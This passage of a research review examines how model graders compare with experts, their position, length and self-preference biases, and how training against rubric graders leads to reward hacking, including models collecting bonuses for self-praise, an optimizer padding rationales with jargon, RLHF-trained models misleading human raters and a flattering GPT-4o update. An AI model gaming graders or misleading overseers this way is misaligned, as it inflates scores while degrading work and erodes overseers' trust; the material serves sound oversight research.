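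A test needs answers that people have some reason to believe, and marking a model wrong for disagreeing with an essentially random label would be pointless. The filter is reasonable as long as nobody treats the benchmark as a sample of typical decisions. Also publishing the results for the discarded pairs would show how much harder they are.

### Separating disagreement from error

Whether a disagreement is worth keeping depends on its cause. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the reasons for disagreement, so the shares are approximate:

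| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different views of what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

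About a quarter of the disagreements come from errors: raters misread a proposal, or call an idea new because they haven't heard of the earlier work. Discussion can correct these errors, and so can adding raters if their mistakes are independent. If each of five raters has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

Adding more raters doesn't settle a disagreement about values. If one researcher wants safe, useful projects and another wants ambitious ones, a vote among 1,000 researchers would show how common each view is, but not which is correct. Averaging the two researchers' judgments could also produce a ranking that suits neither.

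Different expectations fall in between. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will work on larger models, at least one will turn out to be wrong, but neither has made a mistake that a colleague could point out today. It makes sense to record each prediction and test it when possible. Until then, a majority vote would make the question look more settled than it is.

A single winner is often enough when a developer has to choose between two tools and the raters agree on what they want. When the outputs' users have different needs, researchers should keep the full distribution of votes and the raters' reasons. For example, a company's engineers might prefer a detailed audit report and its board a short one. Separate rankings would let the company give each group the report it needs, because a combined ranking would hide the difference.

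Individual votes also matter when a minority of raters has noticed something specific. Suppose four raters prefer a safety rationale because it is clear, and a fifth rejects it because the main test used an older version of the model. If the fifth rater is right, the rationale may be worthless, so someone should check the claim instead of counting it as one vote against four.

Evaluators can also use split votes to test graders, instead of discarding the difficult pairs. If six of ten experts prefer X to Y, the best score can go to a grader that predicts a 60% share for X. With a squared-error penalty, a prediction of 60% would receive no penalty, and a prediction of 99% would receive a penalty of $(0.99 - 0.60)^2$, or about 0.15. A grader that always picks the majority's favourite with near certainty would therefore be penalised whenever the experts are closely split.

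## How well do model graders match experts?

Experts are slow, and few developers can pay them to rate hundreds of outputs after every change to a system. Many developers instead use a *model grader*, a language model that scores or compares outputs. On TASTE, even the best model matched the experts' choices less often than people did. Results on other open-ended tasks vary widely.

### Four forms of grading

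A model grader can score a single output, such as 7 out of 10, or choose the better of two. In either case, the developer can give the grader a reference answer or a rubric with criteria to mark as met or not met.

Some graders combine these forms. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) describes one that reads several research questions together to compare them. It marks each question as relevant or irrelevant to a set of background papers, then scores the relevant ones from 0 to 3 on three aspects of novelty.

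When model graders give a single score, it tends to fall near the middle of the scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested models on research ideas that people had rated for novelty from 1 to 5. The models mostly answered 3 or 4 and rarely identified the ideas people had given a 1 or a 5. Such a grader is of little use to a developer who wants to find the best and worst outputs.

### Marking an audit report with a rubric

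A rubric score is usually

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total weight of the criteria met}}{\text{total of the positive weights}}$$

Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so meeting one lowers the score. They don't count in the divisor, so a report with every good quality and no faults scores 1. If the total is negative, the score is 0.

Suppose an auditor writes: "The model flatters its users. In 30 of 200 test conversations, it praised a business plan with an obvious flaw. We tested it only in English. It will flatter users in any language."

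| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific behaviour | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Says how often the behaviour occurred in tests | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| States a limit of the tests | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Rules out another explanation | 3 | No | 0 |
| Draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | −2 | Yes | −2 |

The report gets 7 of 12 points, or 0.58. A grader working from an overall impression might also give it about 6 out of 10, but nobody could tell why. The rubric scores show that the auditor made an unsupported claim about other languages and didn't check whether the model simply can't recognize a bad plan. If two graders disagree about the report, they can find the criterion they scored differently.

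A rubric can also exclude good answers that its author didn't think of. Another auditor might discover that the developer's training data rewarded praise for bad plans, and document this without holding any test conversations. That report could be more useful to the developer but would lose the three points for frequency. The criterion "gives evidence that a reader can check" would give credit to both reports, but the grader would need more judgment to apply it. A rubric that named flattery as the behaviour to find would be even stricter, giving little credit to a report on a different, equally real problem. These gaps matter more when developers use rubric scores as training rewards.

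### Weak proposals that pass

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize badly designed research before anyone runs the experiments. It contains 1,099 proposals extracted from papers submitted to ICLR, without their results. The conference's reviewers had scored each paper for soundness, and the benchmark includes only those with clearly high scores (641 proposals) or clearly low ones (458).

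On average, the 12 models passed 74.0% of the weak proposals. A stricter prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, lowered this to 19.9%, but it also lowered the share of sound proposals that the models recognized from 91.8% to 36.2%.

| Grader | Weak rejected, standard prompt | Sound accepted, standard prompt | Weak rejected, strict prompt | Sound accepted, strict prompt |
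|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

The strict prompt made the models reject proposals more often, but overall it didn't make them better at telling the proposals apart. The average of the two success rates, which would be 50% for random guessing, was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3% with the strict prompt, while GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6% to 50% because it rejected every proposal.

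The reviewers had read the full papers, so they may have seen weaknesses that the proposals didn't reveal. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. With the standard prompt, the models still passed 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how often two researchers would agree.

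GPT-5.4 did notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It would have looked almost perfect on a test made only of such planted flaws.

### Verdicts that depend on the wording

In October 2026, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities published *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study of how graders judge novelty. They chose highly rated ICLR papers whose reviewers had praised their originality, and poorly rated ones whose reviewers had disputed it. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single attempt, and assumed that these were less novel than the best human ideas.

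A computer science professor checked that assumption on 30 pairs without knowing who or what had written each idea, and preferred the human idea in all 30. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest grader at comparing ideas, had chosen wrongly on 25 of those pairs.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version said that conference reviewers had found one idea in a pair novel and the other not, and asked which was novel. Another asked the same question without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included an AI-written idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower without the mention of reviewers, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so the grader is unstable even if some of the labels are wrong.

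Detailed criteria didn't reliably improve accuracy. When six models judged single human-written ideas, removing the definition of novelty from the prompt made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 less accurate but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate. Giving the graders related papers also had mixed results. One grader initially agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a mere combination.

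This instability could easily change which system wins a comparison. Sternlicht and colleagues had graders compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model made by the same company. Changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also found low agreement between model graders and experts, in a much larger collection of 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* found that models rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, while specialists preferred the questions that the papers' authors had pursued.

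Models and experts agree more on some other tasks. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a study in which an AI grader and former journal editors both preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid human experts in most cases. Their agreement is encouraging because the editors knew what a useful review looks like. However, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and models can also agree because they share a bias. Their study tested 11 models, all now outdated, against 20 collections of human ratings. On graded ratings, every model agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts.

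### What a reference critique adds

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a reference helps a model grade critiques. GPT-4 Turbo drafted reference critiques, and human experts corrected them. Model graders then scored other critiques of the same work with and without these references, and the researchers compared the scores with those of three human experts.

| Grader | Correlation with human marks, with reference | Without reference |
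|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Claude Instant | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

People averaged 0.79, so references closed more than half the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and a human expert. They barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, perhaps because a grader has to understand both critiques before it can compare them.

Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 score critiques from 1 to 10 and told it to treat the reference critique as an 8, so that a critique could score higher than the reference. GPT-4 Turbo's own critiques of single answers averaged 7.84, the highest score in the main comparison. That score may be too high, because the critic, the grader and the first drafts of the references all came from the GPT-4 family.

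### Order and length

Many model graders favour whichever output comes first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of graders in several languages, found this bias on every criterion it covered, including truthfulness and safety.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, showed four families of openly available models the same pairs of answers in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the grader chose a different winner after the swap. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high. If a grader ignored the order and chose answer A with probability $q$ each time, its two verdicts would differ with probability

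$$2q(1-q)$$

This is never more than 50%. For Google's Gemma 2 the rate was 78.8%, so the order must have decided many of its verdicts.

The standard remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This treats both outputs equally, but it discards any information in the conflicting verdicts. A grader that always chose the first output would tie on every pair. Sternlicht and colleagues ran each comparison three times in each order, and with some prompts even Claude Opus 4.6 tied on 35% of pairs. Counting ties as errors rather than as half a point can change which system looks better.

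Length also sways many graders. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a pair a tie but the model grader chose a winner, it picked the longer text 68.7% of the time. Two of the smaller models, however, favoured long texts slightly less than people did. A good reference may reduce the bias towards length. Lan and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-4 gave longer critiques higher marks when it had a reference.

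Graders may also respond to authors' claims about their own work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, found that ChatGPT gave higher scores for quality to abstracts with explicit claims of novelty. The difference was usually largest for originality. Some of those papers probably were more novel, so the study doesn't prove that the wording caused the higher scores. Researchers could test this by having ChatGPT score the same abstract with and without the claim.

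### Do graders favour their own model?

It isn't enough to count how often a model prefers its own answers, because those answers may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, therefore compared different graders' rankings of the same answer:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other graders} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}$$

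Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 real questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each. Every model showed self-preference, ranking its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average.

The graders showed this self-preference without knowing which model had written which answer, and it became slightly weaker when the researchers told them. It appeared with and without a list of five criteria. Ansari and colleagues cite a similar result by Pombal and colleagues, who found self-preference even with objective yes-or-no rubrics.

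This measure compares graders with one another rather than with doctors, so a model that ranks its own answer higher than the others do might be right, because it knows a medical fact that the other seven missed. But that can't easily explain why all eight models favoured themselves, including those whose answers were among the weakest.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar preference for answers from other models in the same family. When they compared different graders' support for the same family's answers, Alibaba's Qwen and 01.AI's Yi both had a bias of 7.6 percentage points. A simpler measure, which compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, gave a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi. But that measure is also affected by answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Familiar wording may be part of the cause of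 the bias, because text from their own family was easier for the graders to predict.

### Panels of graders

A common remedy is to average the verdicts of models from several developers, which dilutes self-preference. In Ansari and colleagues' test, the 1.22-place advantage that a model gives its own answer would shrink to about 0.15 places in the average of all eight graders.

Panels are much less effective against errors that their members share. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent graders a panel of $n$ is worth:

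$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here $r$ is the average correlation between the graders' errors. If $r$ is 0, the panel counts as $n$ graders, and if $r$ is 1, it counts as one. The main panel had ten graders, made from five small models with two prompts each. Its $r$ was 0.21, so the ten votes counted as about 3.5.

More capable graders shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 grade 400 pairs of chatbot answers, each with a known better answer. The three models come from different companies, but their errors had a correlation ($r$) of 0.56, which makes them worth 1.41 independent graders. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote was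 right 68.0% of the time, while the models averaged 71%.

Adding weaker models can help because they make different mistakes. A panel of six leading models and five small ones scored 71.3% on the safety pairs, better than the three leading models' 68.0%. On the first set of pairs it scored 91.5%, slightly worse than those three.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that even a panel of graders from seven model families was worth only about two independent graders. The graders decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel scored about the same as its best member on one set of sentences (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on another (77.7% against 84.2%). Kohli notes that an influential 2024 study in favour of panels compared them with their average member, which is easier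 to beat than the best one.

The comparison with the best member is a little unfair to panels, because a developer without an answer key doesn't know which member is best. The tasks were also much simpler than grading an audit report. But the results are a good reason not to treat a unanimous vote as proof. On the first set of sentences, when all nine graders agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. A developer who sent only the split votes to experts would miss the 9.1% of unanimous votes that were wrong.

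## What happens when outputs are trained to score well?

A model grader can agree with experts on a sample of critiques and still be a poor guide for training. The sample shows only how accurate the grader is on critiques a model ordinarily writes. Training makes high-scoring critiques more common, including any that the grader overrates, so the model's critiques gradually stop resembling the sample. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the grader's errors raise a model's scores while the quality of its work stays the same or falls.

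Most experiments on reward hacking train models to answer questions, follow instructions or solve maths problems. Their results apply to critiques and audit reports only by analogy, but the analogy is close because developers train critics with the same methods and similar graders. A few studies, described later, examined critiques or rationales directly.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as

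$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the part of a grader's error that repeats when it scores the same output again, such as extra marks for a confident tone. Noise is the part that changes. A model trained on these scores can learn to use a confident tone, but it can't learn to benefit from noise.

Picking the highest-scoring output already selects for quality, bias and noise together. Suppose a critic writes many critiques of one program, and their quality, bias and noise vary independently along bell curves with standard deviations of 6, 3 and 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 7, because $6^2 + 3^2 + 2^2 = 7^2$. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 critiques is about 17.5 points above the mean, of which 12.9 points are quality, 3.2 are bias and 1.4 are noise. Picking that critique still improves quality, but by about 4.6 points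 less than the score rises.

Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose another grader scores ordinary critiques perfectly, and their scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. One critique in 1,000 has an irrelevant feature that earns it 100 points, although it is only average in quality. A test on 100 critiques would have a 90% chance of missing all of these critiques, so the grader would probably look perfect.

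| Critiques to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 66 | 65 |
| 100 | 77 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 62 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

The highest-scoring critique is usually good when it is chosen from up to about 100, but when it is chosen from 5,000 it is almost always one that the grader mistakenly scored too high. Training can have the same effect as choosing from a very large number, because each step starts from outputs that earlier steps favoured.

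Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate them. When they selected outputs with a small model, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of many outputs, the curve was close to

$$d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

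where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the outputs from the original ones, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ reflects the reward model's errors. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and any further selection makes the outputs worse. Larger reward models could withstand more selection before the decline.

### A weak and a strong training grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a training grader decided which criteria each answer met. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others.

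A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the grading but did not influence the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training grader marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is

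$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If an answer gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate of wrong credits is 40%. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out credits that only one or two members reject.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
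|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, about two thirds of the model's new credits in medicine were wrong by the end of training. This was hard to predict from the 82.9% agreement, because training depends mostly on new credits, while the agreement figure also counted the many criteria that the grader correctly marked as unmet.

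HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, showed a similar difference. The model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak grader about as much as the small one.

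Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination only once, and the panel may share some of the training graders' errors. They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They had the model write an answer with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answer without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it.

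### Three kinds of grading error

The four main runs produced 53,447 wrong credits, which the researchers sorted into three kinds with GPT-5.4's help. This table gives invented examples from an audit of a chatbot.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the grader wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating part of a requirement as all of it | 36.0% | Gives the number of failures and the number of tests | "It failed 30 times" |
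| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | Says that the auditors tested only in English | A report whose examples all happen to be in English |
| Treating something related as the same | 29.4% | Shows that the chatbot flatters its users | Evidence that the chatbot is polite |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of grading by rubric. But OpenAI made both training graders, so the similarity could also come from their shared background.

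### Scoring well on an incomplete rubric

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained in medicine with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

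The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities without using the rubric. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The panel preferred the shorter originals, even though model graders often favour long answers. Asking about conciseness may have led the panel to give length more weight, but that can't easily explain the drop in factual correctness.

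The rubrics are a likely cause. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the grader to check whether something was true or absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and contained more false claims.

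An audit rubric could easily have the same imbalance, because listing every way a report could mislead is much harder than asking for a description of the tests, a failure rate and a list of limitations. A model trained on such a rubric might write reports that have all the expected parts but more mistakes. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric to see whether the problem went away.

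### Which errors a model finds first

A real grader has many biases at once, which makes it hard to see when a model starts to exploit one. Wang and colleagues therefore added a known bias to a model grader. Each output earned its ordinary rubric score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had one irrelevant feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of itself or a particular format. They used the ordinary score to measure quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

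In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, and earlier if the feature already tended to appear in good outputs. Self-praise was at first more common in bad outputs, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it on each task. Reward hacking never appeared in the other two combinations, perhaps because the feature was too rare.

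Some bonuses did more damage than others. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised it only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. But a general test with a model grader didn't always reveal the problem. After training on instructions, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5 on that test, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus.

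An AI agent read the training records without seeing the bonuses and identified the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking completely in three runs, because a change in style is hard to notice without comparing early and late outputs.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which error a model will exploit first by calculating its *exposure*:

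$$\text{outputs per step} \times \text{share with the flaw} \times \text{share of those that the grader accepts}$$

The training runs used 256 outputs per step. If the grader accepts a flaw 90% of the time but the flaw appears in only 0.3% of outputs, about 0.7 outputs with that flaw will earn a reward at each step. A flaw that the grader accepts only half the time but that appears in 4% of outputs will earn about 5.1 rewards per step, so the model should learn it first. In the 12 main runs with exploitation, the flaw with the highest exposure always came first, while the flaw with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six.

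A more accurate grader can be worse for training. Lyu and colleagues compared a grader that was 97.9% accurate on a fixed test with one that was 93.3% accurate. The more accurate grader accepted more of the empty answers that the models already tended to write, so on hard problems they exploited it in all three runs, compared with only one for the other grader.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When a model rarely finds the right answer, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. This would be a serious weakness in training critics, because overseers most need help with flaws that are hard to find. But the experiments used maths problems, and Lyu and colleagues first had to teach the models to produce the flaws. Models that hadn't been taught almost never produced them, and showed no exploitation within 300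 training steps.

### Critiques and rationales

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that rewarding recall led to long lists of criticisms. It also examined rewards that depend only on whether the critic picks the better of two answers. Because these rewards ignore the critique, a flawed critique is rewarded as much as a sound one when the choice is correct, and a critic can often choose correctly by guessing. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed about 26% of the time, compared with about 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

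Those percentages may be too high because the critiques were judged by their similarity to human ones. The risk still exists, but it was far smaller in maths, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case of reward hacking in which an automatic optimizer repeatedly rewrote a model's prompt to raise a grader's scores for the model's rationales. The grader gave extra credit for certain technical terms, and the optimizer settled on a prompt that added the same introduction, full of those terms, to every rationale. The scores rose, although the introduction had no real content. The optimizer exploited the grader without retraining the model.

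The developers had made a similar mistake with the grader. They adjusted its prompt until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a sample of 15 code directories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54 repositories.

A grader can also slow the training of a critic that can identify the right answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic assessed another model's solutions. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when it had to persuade a model grader of the correct verdict. The paper suggests that the grader's verdicts may have been too inconsistent or too hard to change.

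None of these studies trained a model to write full audit reports or safety cases, so for those the evidence remains indirect.

### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of its criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways nearly always earns one.

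They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader. With the full rubric, the medical score GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter model rose to 72%, while the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The table gives the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores for this model.

| Training | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
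|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the share of criteria that the training grader accepted and the stronger grader rejected fell only from 37.3% to 29.5%. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than using the full rubric, perhaps because the remaining criteria didn't cover everything that mattered.

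Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states the same requirement in three ways and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria together solves this, and it improved the results further.

The table also suggests stopping training earlier. The ordinary science model at its peak was ten points better than the model with hidden criteria was late in training. But a developer needs a better grader to find that peak, and the one in this study cost about 20 times as much to run as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues' measure of what the model does without the rubric could be a cheaper way to decide when to stop.

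### Attacking a rubric before training

Hiding criteria at random doesn't correct a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents contained no prevention trials. One criterion in the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", even though a lack of evidence isn't evidence of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

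Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such questions. Claude Opus 5 then tried to write a high-scoring answer to each, honest or not, and checked the answer against a list of claims that the evidence allowed or ruled out. Depending on which model wrote the rubrics, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as an honest one on 8% to 26% of the questions. Auditors face the same situation whenever their tests can't settle a question, and a rubric that requires a firm conclusion would reward them for making one up.

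On 45 especially difficult questions, the failure rate ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the lists of allowed claims never failed, partly because the same lists determined which answers counted as dishonest. The rates depend heavily on the checker. For one set of rubrics and answers, Claude Opus 5 found failures on 33% of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 76%. Qin and colleagues didn't train any models, so these figures show what a determined writer can exploit, not whether training would lead a model to the same exploits.

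*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to repair rubrics. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and another confirms that it has a serious defect. A third revises the rubric, which must then give the bad answer a lower score. For example, a rubric that checks only for the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

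After up to seven rounds of repair, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible weaknesses instead of writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 training comparisons, although the lead over the best rival was often small.

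The number of criteria hardly changed, so longer rubrics alone don't explain the improvement. But the method depends on a model to recognize the defects, so it can't repair a weakness that this model also overlooks. The training tests measured only the quality of the final answers, so they provide only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking.

### Training on human approval

People can also reward outputs that only look good. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a model learns from human ratings or an automatic imitation of them. One model, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

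| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitating ratings of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, imitating votes on chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. The question-answering results are fairly directly relevant to oversight, because an argument for an answer is a short rationale. For years, researchers cited the study as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

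*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems with the setup. The training program cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passages. Training could therefore reward a persuasive argument but had almost no way to reward a correct answer.

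With full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version based on chatbot votes, not the human ratings. In the successful run, they had also changed the model and asked it to reason step by step, so the missing information might not have been the only cause. To check, they kept those changes but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but didn't fall as the reward rose.

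Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human raters often can't check everything either. That is true of someone who reads an audit report without access to the evidence. But an auditor normally has the evidence, so it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model being trained. The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

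Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead, and point out that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed to the flattery.

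## How can a grader's errors be measured and corrected?

Anyone who relies on a model grader needs to know how often it is wrong, and in which direction. The usual way to find out is to compare it with experts:

1. Draw a random sample from the outputs that the grader will score.
2. Have at least two experts judge each output independently, without seeing the grader's verdict.
3. Run the grader on the same outputs and count both kinds of error: bad outputs that it accepts and good outputs that it rejects.
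4. Repeat the comparison whenever the outputs change, especially after training a model on the grader's scores.

The second step is easy to get wrong. A grader will look more accurate than it is if the people checking it can see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model grader to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalogue. The people who checked the grader saw its verdicts on their forms, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls their answers towards the grader's.

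The third step gives the grader's *sensitivity*, which is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its *specificity*, which is the share of bad outputs it rejects.

### When most outputs are good

Suppose an expert and a model grader judge the same 100 criticisms:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| Grader: incorrect | 6 | 3 | 9 |
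| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

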